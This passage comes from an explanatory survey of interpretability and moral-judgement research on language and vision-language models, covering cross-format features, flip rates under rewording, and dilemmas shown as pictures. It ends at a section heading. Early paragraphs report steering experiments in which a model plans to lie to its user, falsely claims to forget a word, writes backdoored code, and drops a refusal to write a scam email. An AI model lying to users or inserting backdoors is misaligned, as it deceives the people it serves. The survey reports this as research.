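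Two of the features that responded to images concerned hidden danger. One was active on discussions of backdoors, which are secret ways into a computer system, and on pictures of hidden cameras, concealed audio recorders and jewellery containing a USB drive. When Templeton and colleagues strengthened this feature, the model wrote a program with a backdoor in it. The other feature was active on insecure code and on pictures of people getting past security measures. These features are the closest the study comes to the purse example, because a hidden camera resembles insecure code in its purpose but not in its appearance.

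Templeton and colleagues also found features for secrecy, manipulation and deception, though the examples they give for these are text. Strengthening the secrecy feature made the model plan, in its written reasoning, to lie to the user. When a user asked the model to forget a word, it claimed to have done so, although a model of this kind cannot. Strengthening a feature for openness and honesty made it answer accurately. These experiments show that concepts connected with honesty can influence behaviour, but not that the model normally uses them to decide whether to be honest. Templeton and colleagues warn that knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different.

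### Eyes in keyboard characters and drawing code

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes an experiment by Julius Tarng, Purvi Goel and Isaac Kauvar on pictures made entirely of text. ASCII art arranges keyboard characters into a picture, such as a face with two @ signs for eyes. SVG is a code format that describes a drawing as a list of shapes with their sizes and positions. In a simple SVG face, an eye may be just an instruction to draw a small black circle.

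The researchers had Claude generate smiley faces in both formats and removed any comments that identified the face or its parts. They then examined Claude Haiku 3.5's activity as it processed the text. One feature responded to the eyes in both faces and to prose about eyes in several languages. Other features responded to mouths, ears, dogs and cats across formats. The researchers found such cross-format features in models up to Claude Sonnet 4.5.

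The eye feature depended on context. An @ sign alone did not activate it, but two @ signs did if they followed an underscore and some slashes that formed the top of a head. In SVG, a small circle activated the feature only after a larger one had outlined a face. Moving the eyes above the rest of the drawing stopped the feature from activating, even when the complete face followed. A language model processes text in order, so when it reached the eyes, it had no information that they belonged to a face.

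This last test changes the picture as well as the order of the text. In ASCII art, eyes above the head are no longer in the face, and in SVG, a filled shape covers whatever the code drew before it. A dog drawn by a person gives a cleaner comparison. Its code described the nose before the eyes, and no nose feature responded. When the researchers moved the line for the nose to after the eyes, a nose feature became active. Since a nose and eyes do not normally overlap, the picture should have looked the same, so the feature was sensitive to the order of the code.

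The features also gave false positives. In another drawing of a dog, a feature for mouths and lips responded most strongly to a curved line that formed part of the mouth. When the researchers moved the code for the mouth and tail away from the code for the eyes, the feature responded most strongly to the dog's collar, a red rounded rectangle. They could not tell whether this was because of the collar's shape or its closeness to the eyes, but they compare the mistake to people seeing faces in clouds. The mistake suggests that the feature tracks what is probably a mouth, given the text so far, which is useful for interpreting crude drawings.

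To test whether the features affected output, the researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 the code for a smiling SVG face and asked for a similar one. Without steering, the model drew another smile. When they subtracted a "say smile" feature, it drew a frown, and at intermediate strength it drew a straight mouth. Subtracting the same feature also turned an ASCII smile into a frown. Adding a "say cat" feature gave the face ears, whiskers and a muzzle. The researchers had found these features by checking which were active on ordinary sentences about smiles or cats, so features identified in prose controlled the shapes in a drawing.

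However, features that respond to a thing were less effective for steering than features that make the model more likely to produce the word for it. Perceiving a smile and drawing one may therefore depend on partly different features. This fits the earlier finding that vision-language models could describe a sketch but not use it to find or count things.

Anthropic presents the work as preliminary, like results shared at a lab meeting, and gives no figures for how often features work across formats. The experiments mainly concerned concrete things, and the researchers left open whether the model has similar features for artistic styles or more abstract ideas. Theft would be a harder case than eyes because it is a relation between two people and an object, and no single line of drawing code depicts it. The drawings were also of familiar kinds, since the web has many ASCII faces and SVG icons.

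### Different circuits for the same task

ASCII art and SVG code reach the model as text, so a feature that responds to both is little evidence about how the model represents photographs, which enter through a separate visual encoder. In *Same Task, Different Circuits*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) compared how vision-language models process the same information when it is given as an image or as text. The five tasks included counting objects, doing arithmetic and deciding whether a scene was happy, sad or neutral. For counting, the model received either a picture of some objects or a list of their names, followed by the same question.

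For each task and medium, they looked for a *circuit*, the smallest set of components that could account for more than 80% of the model's performance. They measured how far the text circuit and the image circuit overlapped by dividing the number of components in both circuits by the number in either. Large circuits overlap somewhat by chance, so they corrected for this:

corrected overlap = (overlap − chance overlap) / (1 − chance overlap)

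Suppose two circuits have 100 components each and share 40. Their overlap is 40/160, or 0.25. If random circuits of the same size had an overlap of 0.10, the corrected score would be 0.15/0.90, or about 0.17. A corrected score of 0 means no more overlap than chance, and 1 means the circuits are identical.

The average across the three models tested was only 18%, but it varied with the part of the prompt the components were processing. The researchers also replaced each part of one circuit with the corresponding part of the other to test whether different components had the same function.

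| Part of the prompt | Average overlap | Effect of swapping the parts |
|---|---|---|
| The image or text that contains the information | Almost none | Performance fell to the level of random components |
| The question | 12% | Little change |
| The last token, where the answer begins | 38% | Little change |

The models therefore handled the question and produced the answer in equivalent ways for text and images, though largely with different components. They processed the image itself quite differently from the text. The equivalence is moderately encouraging for value transfer, since a judgement about a picture could use the same kind of computation as a judgement about a sentence. But if training on text mainly changes the components used for text, it may leave their counterparts for images unchanged. Nikankin and colleagues did not test this, and none of their tasks involved a moral judgement.

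The models were usually more accurate with text than with images, and the researchers suspected that timing was part of the reason. An image's representation became more like that of the matching text as it passed through the layers, but much of this happened after the model had already moved information from the image to the tokens that would produce the answer. To make the later representations available sooner, the researchers ran the model once, saved its activity for the image at a late layer, and inserted that activity at an earlier layer during a second run. This raised accuracy on images by an average of 4.6 percentage points, closing about 32% of the gap with text.

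The gain may be inflated because it comes from the best of many pairs of layers tried. But a similar procedure applied to text usually helped less, so extra computation alone probably doesn't explain the improvement. The gain was largest for one model's judgements of whether scenes were happy, sad or neutral (17.8 points) and small for recalling facts about a pictured person or landmark (0.3 to 2.4 points). Two thirds of the overall gap remained, so late alignment explains at most part of it.

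### How early text and images align

Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues also found alignment in the later layers in *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs* (2025). They connected CLIP to a small language model and trained only the link between them. Because the language model did not change, they could use sparse autoencoders that other researchers had already trained on its text activity. The autoencoders described the image activity well only from around layer 18 of 26, where the active features also began to match what the pictures showed.

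Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026), in *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*, reached a different conclusion about Gemma 3 4B, a small vision-language model from Google. To get a direction for a word such as "Jupiter", they took the model's activity for the word at a given layer and subtracted the average activity for 100 other words. They then adjusted a grey image until the activity it produced at that layer pointed in a similar direction, and asked GPT-5 what the image showed. If GPT-5 recognised Jupiter, the word's direction must have contained some information about what the planet looks like.

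The study tested more than 100 concepts. When the question named the category, as in "What animal is in the image?", GPT-5 recognised more than 50% of the first-layer images for animals, 70% for seasons, 50% for activities and 30% for celebrations. There are only four seasons, so a guess would often be right. Without the hint, GPT-5 reliably recognised only the animals. Some images contained written words, which is evidence that the model links a word with a picture of its letters, but not that it links the word with the thing's appearance. Images for famous people and nationalities almost never worked. A failure could be due to the method, so the study sets only a lower limit on the amount of alignment.

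A simpler test used real photographs. In the early and late layers of Gemma 3, the direction for "apple" was closer to the activity for pictures of apples than for pictures of oranges, and the reverse held for "orange". In the middle layers, both directions were closer to random noise than to any fruit picture, and few of the synthesised images were recognisable. Another model, InternVL 3, did not show this failure, so it may be specific to Gemma.

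The early and late findings are compatible because they concern different degrees of alignment between images and text. Wybitul and colleagues showed that some images can be made to resemble a word's representation from the start, and that photographs of apples resemble the word "apple" slightly more than photographs of oranges do. Neither result means that an ordinary photograph activates the same features as a sentence. In *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) traced features through the same Gemma model and found features that combined visual appearance with meaning only in the higher layers. They also found features that grouped images by how they looked, which suggests that the language model represents visual information in a partly separate space.

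Text and image features that correspond may still point in different directions. Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Concept, Different Directions*, trained separate autoencoders on image and text vectors from CLIP and three similar models, then paired features that were active on matching pictures and captions. In CLIP, the image and text features for baseball were about 55 degrees apart (a cosine distance of 0.42), and those for policemen were 60 degrees apart. Pairing features by when they are active does not guarantee that they represent exactly the same concept, but paired features pointed in different directions in all four models.

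The choice of method therefore affects whether researchers find a shared feature. Lee and colleagues prove that an autoencoder with enough capacity will tend to give the image and text versions of a concept separate features if their directions differ. Image features are also harder to interpret. *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities* (Liao, Yang and Wei, 2026) measures the consistency of the inputs that activate each feature in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. At one layer, the average score was 0.869 for text but 0.492 for images. A feature for a park bench, for example, might also respond to the grass around it. Failing to find a shared feature for theft in photographs and prose would thus be weak evidence that the model has no shared concept.

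### From an active feature to a decision

If a feature is active on both a photograph and a sentence, the model represents something the two have in common, but it may make little use of that representation. Templeton and colleagues examined the features active when Claude 3 Sonnet had to name the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. They switched off each feature in turn and measured the effect on the correct answer, Sacramento. The ten features with the largest effects included only three of the ten most active. They also included the feature for Bryant's team, the Los Angeles Lakers, although 69 other features were more active. The researchers call the example somewhat cherry-picked, so the exact numbers may not generalise, but it shows that strong activity can be a poor guide to importance.

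Steering provides evidence that a feature can affect output, but researchers often push features far beyond their normal range. Claude 3 Sonnet normally refused to write an email asking someone to send money, but it wrote one when Templeton and colleagues set a feature for scam emails to ten times its highest observed activity. We cannot infer from this what role, if any, the feature plays in the ordinary refusal. In the purse example, strengthening a theft feature might make the assistant describe a theft, condemn one or help to plan one. The feature represents a kind of event, so it differs from a vector that represents a value, such as protecting other people.

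To show that a model relies on a feature for a decision, researchers need to remove the feature when it is active at its normal strength and check whether the decision changes. Templeton and colleagues came close to this. They asked the model how to make methamphetamine, and when it began to refuse, they estimated how much each feature contributed to the word "cannot". The largest contribution came from a general feature for harm, which was also active on text about violence and credit-card theft. This is better evidence about a refusal than the steering results, but it concerns one request in prose, and the estimate only approximates the effect of switching the feature off.

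Researchers could run such a test on the request to unlock the phone from the purse by removing a theft feature and comparing the effect with that of removing other features of similar strength. If the assistant still refused, the result would be inconclusive, because other components might carry the same information. This probably happened with the attention heads that locate parts of a sketch. Researchers would also have to repeat the test with the photograph, the drawing and the fable, since a model can use different components for the same task in different media.

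## Moral verdicts when the same situation is told differently

A language model could use the same features to process a theft in a news item and a theft in a fable, and still condemn only one of them. Researchers can check for this directly in text by measuring the flip rate, which is the share of verdicts that change between two versions of a dilemma.

### How often a model disagrees with itself

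Models usually choose each token partly at random, so a model can give two different verdicts on the same text. The flip rate includes these changes as well as any that the rewriting causes. Suppose a model changes its verdict on 8% of dilemmas when asked again with the same wording, and on 9% when asked with new wording. The new wording then accounts for only about one percentage point. A flip rate therefore means little without a measure of *self-consistency*, which is how reliably the model repeats its verdict on an unchanged text.

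A model's self-consistency also helps predict which of its verdicts will flip when a dilemma is edited. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, asked four models for 15 verdicts on each of 200 dilemmas. They estimate that flips were about twice as common on dilemmas where a model's verdicts on the original text varied a lot as on those where they varied a little.

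### Changing the narrator

Their main experiment used 2,939 posts from r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask strangers who was at fault. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, wrote 11 altered versions of each post. Some changed trivial details, such as the weather. Others changed the point of view or added a persuasive remark, such as a claim that the narrator's friends agreed with them. The four models gave 129,156 verdicts on the altered posts. Each verdict blamed the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one, or asked for more information. A verdict counted as a flip if it differed from the model's most common verdict in three runs on the original post.

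| Model | Surface edits (% flipped) | Point of view (% flipped) | Persuasive remarks (% flipped) | Original posts on which three runs disagreed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 7.3 | 17.2 | 12.1 | 3.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.1 | 22.8 | 10.7 | 6.2 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 8.2 | 27.0 | 10.6 | 13.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 7.6 | 30.2 | 10.0 | 9.8 |
| All four | 7.5 | 24.3 | 10.8 | 8.3 |

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that surface edits flip verdicts about as often as rerunning the same post does. This fits the results for DeepSeek and Qwen, but GPT-4.1's verdict flipped on 7.3% of surface edits and varied between runs on only 3.9% of the original posts. The last column also overstates the noise, because it counts a post if any of three runs disagrees, whereas a flip involves only one new run. If a model gives its usual verdict 97% of the time, its verdicts will differ across three runs about 9%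 of the time, but a single new run will differ from the usual verdict only 3% of the time. So surface edits probably have a small effect beyond the noise. Changing the point of view has a much larger effect, however the noise is measured.

One post was about a gaming chair that an ex had given the narrator. These are lines from the original and from the third-person version.

| Original | Third-person version |
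|---|---|
| "I dated my ex for around 7 months" | "The main person dated their partner for around 7 months" |
| "he gave me his old gaming chair cuz I needed one" | "their partner gave the main person an old gaming chair" |
| "he said keep the chair" | "the partner told the main person to keep the chair" |

At least three of the four models changed their verdict on this post. Both versions have the same chair, gift and promise, but the rewrite drops the slang and changes "my ex" to "their partner". Two reviewers checked 100 of the altered posts and agreed that all kept the central conflict, but one noticed unintended changes in 19 and the other in 8.

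The 24.3% figure averages two kinds of rewrite, so it does not measure the effect of changing the narrator alone. The third-person version, which replaced "I" with "the main person", flipped 27.3% of verdicts. The other version kept the "I" and only removed the forum's jargon, so that "AITA" became "Am I at fault", and it flipped 21.3%. Changing the narrator therefore seems to add only about six points. The researchers also changed the answer options to suit each version, replacing the forum's acronyms with plain labels such as "At_Fault". They did not test the original posts with the new labels, so some of the flips may have come from the labels rather than the story.

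In *ABHBench*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) kept the options fixed and changed the point of view. In their scenario, adapted from a video game, an android can get information that would protect people only by shooting another android. They either told the model that it was the android and asked it to choose, or described the android from outside and asked which option the model preferred. They ran each version 118 times per model on seven models in each of five conditions, some with dialogue or images. After correction for multiple tests, 13 of the 35 comparisons showed a significant difference. With text alone, Gemma 3 27B chose to shoot 38.1% of the time as the android and 91.5% as an observer, while OpenAI's o3 went from 87.3% to 50.0%. So point of view can matter even when the options stay the same. But the versions differ by more than pronouns, because the observer gives a preference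 about someone else's decision instead of making the decision.

### Changing the question

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also changed how they asked for the verdict without changing the text. On unedited posts, asking for the explanation before the verdict changed 22.8% of verdicts. Moving the instructions to the system prompt, a message that sets up the conversation, changed 22.5%. On a larger sample of 1,200 original and altered posts, verdicts from these structured prompts agreed only 67.6% of the time. With extended reasoning, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the same verdict under all three structured prompts for 69.2% of texts, barely more than the 67.8% without it.

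The researchers conclude that the way of asking affects the verdict more than any change they made to the stories. The comparison is not quite fair, because they chose the 1,200 texts so that four verdicts were equally common. In the full collection, more than half of the original verdicts blamed the other party, and those verdicts were the least likely to flip. The sample therefore had a larger share of easily flipped verdicts than the full collection.

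When the researchers gave models the post with no instructions, 55.0% of verdicts changed. The models often just offered advice, and the share of responses that blamed the narrator fell from 38.2% to 9.2%. Some of these changes are probably classification errors, because another model sorted the free-form responses into the five verdicts, and it matched two human annotators on only 48% and 56% of a small sample. It did much better at judging whether a response blamed the narrator.

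Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, shows how a question can hide a model's view. Let *p*₊ be the probability that a model supports an action when "yes" means support ("Do you approve?"), and *p*₋ the probability when "no" means support ("Do you oppose?"). Then

stance = *p*₊ + *p*₋ − 1

bias = *p*₊ − *p*₋

A model that answers "no" 90% of the time to both questions has *p*₊ = 0.1 and *p*₋ = 0.9. Its stance is 0 and its bias is −0.8, so we can't infer its view of the action from its confident answer to either question alone.

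Huang tested ten recent models on 20 moral dilemmas, in about 1.35 million trials. Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended thinking had a bias of −0.91. Most of this (−0.70) was a preference for the word "no", and the rest was a preference for the option printed last. GPT-5.6-Luna appeared almost unbiased on yes/no questions. But when Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with letters and balanced their order and meaning, the model still tended to agree with whatever the question proposed (0.42 on a scale with a maximum of 1). So newer models still have the problem, and a test that only reverses the question can miss it.

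The remedy that worked was to let the model state its decision in its own words and have a second model record it. Recording models from two families agreed on 99.3% of the decisions that both scored. The recorded decisions also correlated well with the model's numerical ratings of the same actions (median 0.87). These results need not conflict with the 55.0% above, because Huang asked the model for a decision, whereas van Nuenen and Sachdeva gave it only the post.

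Recent models seem to give mostly the same verdicts when only the wording of a story changes. Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, gave five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, ten dilemmas in two wordings each. Every model gave the same verdict on nine or ten of the ten pairs. But with only ten pairs, the true rate of changed verdicts could easily be 20% or more.

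Test design can also greatly change the result. *Same Facts, Different Updates* (2026) reports how often a patient's race, wealth or role as a caregiver changes a model's choice between two patients. For GPT-5-mini, moralised wording raised this rate from 61% to 92% for race. In a separate comparison, race shifted the model's choices by 45 percentage points when the test presented cases in pairs, but by only 5 when it presented them independently.

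### Changes that carry moral information

A flipped verdict is a failure only if the new version gives no reason to judge differently, and some retellings do give one. Someone describing their own conduct may leave out the worst of it or show remorse. A neutral third-person account removes both signals, and readers may trust it more because the narrator has nothing to gain. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva acknowledge that their rewrites can change how intentional an action seems. The main changes in these studies fall into the following groups.

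| Change | Should the verdict change? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Weather, order of options, "approve" or "oppose" | No | It says nothing about anyone's conduct |
| Forum jargon replaced by plain English | No | The facts and the speaker stay the same |
| First person replaced by neutral third person | Rarely | It may affect how far to trust the account |
| Narrator expresses an emotion | Sometimes | Remorse bears on blame, but less on whether the act was acceptable |
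| Narrator reports what friends think | Slightly | Their opinion is weak evidence |
| Narrator admits having done this before | Often | It is a new fact about their conduct |
| A stranger becomes the narrator's child | Often | Many people think they owe more to their family |

If the change of narrator carried moral information, most models should shift in the same direction. In the android scenario, five of the 13 significant differences were towards shooting and eight were away from it. Models could give different weight to the same information, but opposite shifts this large look more like arbitrary sensitivity to the narrator than careful reading.

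A remark that should matter only a little can change a model's moral verdict. In one of van Nuenen and Sachdeva's posts, a man asks whether he was wrong to question his girlfriend's choice of caffeinated tea, which tends to make her anxious. Three of the four models blamed no one, but when the researchers replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three blamed him. Across all the posts, such self-justification raised the share of verdicts against the narrator by 1.9 percentage points. The new sentence adds no facts about what happened, though people may also distrust someone who insists on their innocence.

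Saim and Jiang (2026), in *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, tested the effect of emotion alone. They added a short phrase such as "Feeling joy" or "Feeling remorse" to 4,678 contested situations, such as buying a puppy from a breeder instead of adopting one. Seven models rated each version from 1 (a clear violation) to 7 (entirely acceptable). Qwen-3-8B's ratings rose by an average of 1.21 points with positive emotions and fell by 1.15 with negative ones, while GPT-5.1's rose by only 0.12 and fell by only 0.24. Remorse, a negative emotion, tended to raise ratings, and relief, a positive one, tended to lower them. Both patterns make some sense, since remorse suggests that the narrator recognises a wrong and relief may suggest that they got away with one.

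The changes in verdict in a second test are harder to defend as sensible reading. The test compared reasonable and unreasonable versions of the same claim, such as expecting a boyfriend to pay for dinner because it is an anniversary or because the speaker cheated on him. Every version in a group was given the same emotion, so the reasonable claim should still have scored higher. The order reversed in up to 20% of groups for the smaller models, but only 3% to 4% for GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash.

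Saim and Jiang also asked four people to rate 100 of the contested situations. Their average rating was 3.82 for the originals, 4.02 for the versions with positive emotions and 4.07 for those with negative ones. The researchers infer that people's ratings don't shift systematically as the models' do. Four raters are too few to establish that, especially since their responses to negative emotions ranged from a drop of 0.26 points to a rise of 0.85. The human averages also moved about as much as GPT-5.1's, though not always in the same direction.

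Changes to the facts call for a different test, because a model that never responded to them would be missing something. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, started with 302 dilemmas in which someone can break a moral rule for a good reason, such as killing a gang leader to save hostages. They wrote versions that spelled out the benefit of breaking the rule, described the victims' suffering vividly, or made the victims the decision-maker's family. They put each version to 22 models 60 times, varying the form of the question and the order of the options, and measured the shift as

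shift = P(break the rule | new version) − P(break the rule | original)

Most shifts in the models' verdicts were between 5 and 15 percentage points towards breaking the rule. A survey of 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas found shifts of similar size: 12.2 points when the victims were family, 10.5 for vivid suffering and 8.3 for stated benefits. Most models responded most strongly to stated benefits, which had the smallest effect of these three on people.

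Models that agreed with people more often on the original dilemmas did not necessarily change their verdicts the way people did when the dilemmas were retold. OpenHermes-2.5, a small model, matched people's verdicts on only 35% of the originals, but when the suffering was described vividly, its shifts had a correlation of 0.61 with theirs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched 50% of the originals, but its shifts had a correlation of 0.20. These estimates are rough because they come from twenty dilemmas, but they suggest that judging a model only by the plain version of a story can be misleading.

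Models can also miss a small change that reverses the moral meaning. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) reports that people think it much worse to campaign for the release of rightfully convicted prisoners than for wrongfully convicted ones. The four older models in the study rated the two campaigns about equally, so they would appear perfectly stable if measured by flip rate.

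### How steady people are

People are not perfectly consistent either. In 1981 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two responses to a disease expected to kill 600. When one option was described as saving 200 people for certain, 72% chose it over a gamble. Only 22% chose the same option when it was described as 400 people dying. Many Labs, a large replication project, found the effect again in 2014 at about half its original size.

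The language a dilemma is told in can have a similar effect. In 2014, Albert Costa and colleagues asked people whether they would push a man off a footbridge to stop a trolley from killing five others. About a fifth said yes when asked in their native language, and a third or more when asked in a foreign one. Most later experiments have found a shift in the same direction, though it is often smaller and does not appear for every dilemma. The evidence on emotion is less settled, and *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) notes that psychologists still dispute how much, and how reliably, emotions unrelated to a dilemma affect moral judgement.

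These human studies compare separate groups of people, so they measure only the net shift in verdicts and can't be compared directly with a model's flip rate. If a rewrite turned 12% of a model's verdicts from guilty to innocent and another 12% from innocent to guilty, the flip rate would be 24% and the net shift zero. A fair comparison would give the same people both versions, some time apart, and would also measure how often they changed their minds about an unchanged text. Models have sometimes done worse than people on the same questions. Huang cites earlier work in which models contradicted themselves on approve/oppose questions far more than people did.

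### Changing the language

Translation changes every word of a story but is meant to keep its facts, so it is a demanding test of whether a verdict depends on wording. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) compares 13 open-weight models and finds that their moral judgements differ substantially between languages. Accuracy was generally highest in English, even when the reference judgements came from Chinese speakers. The models' reasoning varied less, and utilitarian arguments were the most common in five of six languages. The models seem to apply similar ideas in each language, but less reliably outside English. This is only weak support for the idea that they learn different moral outlooks from different languages.

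Differences between languages may be largest when the story leaves something open. *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* (2026) compared ratings in nine languages for stories about institutions such as courts or public offices. Ratings diverged more when it was uncertain whether the institution would fail. When the story stated the failure outright, they diverged no more than for ordinary personal dilemmas. If the outcome is uncertain, a model has to make assumptions, and these could depend on the language.

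Most of these tests change the language of the story and the language of the reasoning together, because a model usually reasons in the language of the prompt. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (2026) argues for varying them separately. If a verdict changed when the story stayed in English and only the reasoning switched to Hindi, misreading the story could not be the cause.

Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages* (July 2026) sampled 309,815 conversations from ordinary use in which users gave Claude a subjective task, spread evenly over three models and 20 languages. Claude labelled each conversation for 339 values, such as honesty or encouragement, and the researchers reduced these to four scales. Responses leaned most towards warmth in Hindi and Arabic, and most towards rigour in English and Russian. Two people asking in different languages for feedback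 on the same business plan might therefore get different impressions of its quality.

However, the study did not give Claude the same request in 20 languages, and Hindi and Russian speakers may want different things from it. The researchers adjusted statistically for the task, the topic and the values that users expressed, but not for differences the labels missed, such as how formal or experienced a user was. The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian* adds that the four scales capture only about 15% of the variation left after these adjustments, and that Claude Sonnet 4.6 did the labelling, so one of the models under study was labelling its own responses and those of related models. Anthropic checked the method on 800 conversations translated into eight languages but could not rule out some remaining bias. Even if the differences are real, Claude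 could give the same verdict in a warmer tone, for example by telling both a Hindi speaker and a Russian speaker that the same plan will fail.

### Fables, satire, verse and dialect

No published study seems to retell an ordinary dilemma as a fable, a satire, a poem or a story in dialect and compare a model's verdicts. Research on restyling harmful requests to get past refusals tests whether a model will help, not how it judges an event.

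*MORABLES* (2025), the closest test that uses fables, asks models to choose the moral of a traditional fable from several options. Only the largest models did well, and even they became inconsistent when the researchers altered the fables or the answer format, which suggests that they partly relied on memory of well-known stories. But a model could identify the lesson of a fox's trick without judging the fox as it would judge a man who did the same thing, or the reverse.

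In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) used the same fables to help show that a model's verdicts can become more consistent without becoming more accurate. They trained a small Gemma model to write arguments about dilemmas from classic novels, and the model itself judged which arguments were best. On ambiguous dilemmas from another source, reversing the order of the options flipped 14.3% of its verdicts before training and 6.6% afterwards. Its accuracy on the fables fell from 56.5% to 53.4%.

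The training also did little to stop the model siding with whoever was telling the story, a problem similar to the one in the narrator study. When the model was given each party's account of the same conflict in turn, it sided with the speaker in 45.3% of cases before training and 44.0% after. Putting four well-chosen examples in the prompt, without any training, lowered this to 26.8% and cut the order flips to 2.1%. But with those examples, the model accepted the user's framing of the problem in 29.0% of advice posts, up from 5.2%.

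## Moral choices when the same situation is shown as a picture

Showing a dilemma as a picture changes more than rewording it does, because models process images and text with largely different components. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*, tested whether six models made the same moral choices when dilemmas were shown as pictures instead of text. They report that pictures made most of the models less responsive to the number of lives at stake and more willing to act for their own benefit. They conclude that safety training in text fails to govern how models respond to images. The experiment shows clearly that the choices changed, but it gives much weaker evidence about why.

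### One dilemma in three forms

The Moral Dilemma Simulation benchmark is a program that generates dilemmas based on moral foundations theory, which traces moral judgements to five concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Each of its 23 dilemmas is a conflict between two of these concerns or within one of them, as when saving some people means killing others. The program varies whether the decision-maker causes the harm directly, whether the harm is a means or a side effect, and whether the decision-maker gains by acting. These three yes/no settings give eight variants of each dilemma, or 184 in total. The program also varies the characters' species, skin colour, gender, age, job, wealth, health and education.

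GPT-4.1-mini turns each set of choices into a short paragraph that ends in a yes/no question. The program then places objects in a scene, gives them random textures and draws the result in the style of a simple two-dimensional video game, with small pixel figures for the characters. It also prints the paragraph in the picture. Unlike with a wordless photograph of the purse theft, a model that could read the text but could not interpret the figures would therefore still have the facts of the dilemma.

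In one dilemma, the model is driving a car with faulty brakes. Six people will die if it stays on course, and three if it turns to the other side of the road. The model has to say whether it will turn, in three conditions:

- *Text:* The model reads the paragraph and must answer only yes or no.
- *Caption:* The model looks at the picture, copies out the printed words and writes a detailed description of the scene, the consequences and the moral conflict. It then receives these two texts without the picture, and again must answer only yes or no.
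- *Image:* The model receives the picture and an instruction to answer yes or no. The numbers six and three appear only in the picture.

Yang and colleagues call the difference between the text and caption answers the *context gap* and attribute it to the extra detail. They call the difference between the caption and image answers the *modality gap* and attribute it to the visual input. If a model turned the car in 80% of such cases in text, 70% with captions and 40% with images, the context gap would be 10 percentage points and the modality gap 30.

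### How the choices changed

The first experiment used 2,105 samples in which only the numbers mattered. The ratio of lives saved to lives lost ranged from 1:10 to 10:1, so a model that takes both numbers into account should answer yes more often as the ratio rises.

| Model | Choices in text and in images |
|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-90B | Acted with a probability of 0.1 at the worst ratio and 0.6 at the best in text, but 0.30 to 0.35 at every ratio in images |
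| LLaVA-v1.6-34B | Acted with a probability of about 0.1 in text and nearly 1.0 in images, whatever the ratio |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Followed the ratio in text, but hardly distinguished saving one person from saving five in images |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | Changed less between conditions than the 8B version |
| GPT-4o-mini | Followed the ratio in text, but much less in images |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | Followed the ratio in both |

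To compare models, Yang and colleagues converted each ratio to a net benefit, so that 10:1 counts as 9 and 1:10 as −9, and measured how steeply the probability of acting rose with net benefit. For LLaMA, a straight line between the two extremes rises by 0.5/18, or about 0.028 per unit of net benefit, in text and by at most 0.05/18, or about 0.003, in images.

LLaVA differs because its slope was close to zero in all three conditions, so it had no sensitivity to numbers that the picture could remove. But its usual answer changed from no to yes. In these dilemmas "yes" means acting, and Yang and colleagues report no version with the question reversed. Huang's work on approve/oppose questions showed that a model can favour one word whatever it means, so LLaVA's apparent readiness to sacrifice people may only be a tendency to say yes to pictures.

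A second experiment, with 71,895 samples, changed one feature at a time. The table gives regression coefficients for two of these features. A negative coefficient means the feature made the model less likely to act.

| Model and feature | Text | Caption | Image |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.6-34B, decision-maker gains by acting | −0.17 | −0.05 | +0.46 |
| LLaMA-3.2-90B, harm is a means to an end | −0.42 | −0.24 | +0.06 |
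| GPT-4o-mini, harm is a means to an end | not significant | −0.02 | +0.15 |

A coefficient *b* multiplies the odds of acting by *e*ᵇ. For LLaVA, personal gain multiplied the odds by about 0.84 in text and 1.58 in images. Its context gap was 0.12 and its modality gap was 0.51, so most of the change came when the picture replaced the caption. The two Qwen models changed similarly. Gemini barely changed, but throughout it favoured its own gain more than the other models did. A general tendency to say yes explains these results less well than it explains LLaVA's answers about numbers, because the regression compares variants with and without the gain in the same medium.

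Yang and colleagues say that pictures made models put self-interest ahead of loyalty to friends. But when loyalty conflicted with another moral concern, most models favoured loyalty more in the caption and image conditions than in text. Both findings can be true, since the experiment measured personal gain and loyalty separately, but then neither shows which one models choose when the two conflict. A tendency to say yes could also contribute to the rise in loyalty. In one dilemma, an elderly person must decide whether to swear an oath at a national ceremony, and "yes" is the loyal answer.

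Pictures also shrank nearly all the models' preferences between kinds of character towards zero. In text, the models had favoured humans over animals, the young over the old, women over men and the poor over the rich. Yang and colleagues treat this weakening as a loss of values. That seems right for the preference for humans over animals, but many people think gender should make no difference to who is saved, so by their standards a model that stopped favouring women would have improved.

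A third experiment, on the trolley problem, is weak evidence for the opposite, that pictures made Qwen3-VL-8B more biased. The share of the model's decisions attributed to the characters' traits rose from 58% with captions to 95% with images, but that share can rise even when the traits' influence falls. If the traits contributed 58 units out of 100 with captions and 19 out of 20 with images, their share would rise to 95% although their influence had fallen by two thirds.

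### Whether seeing caused the change

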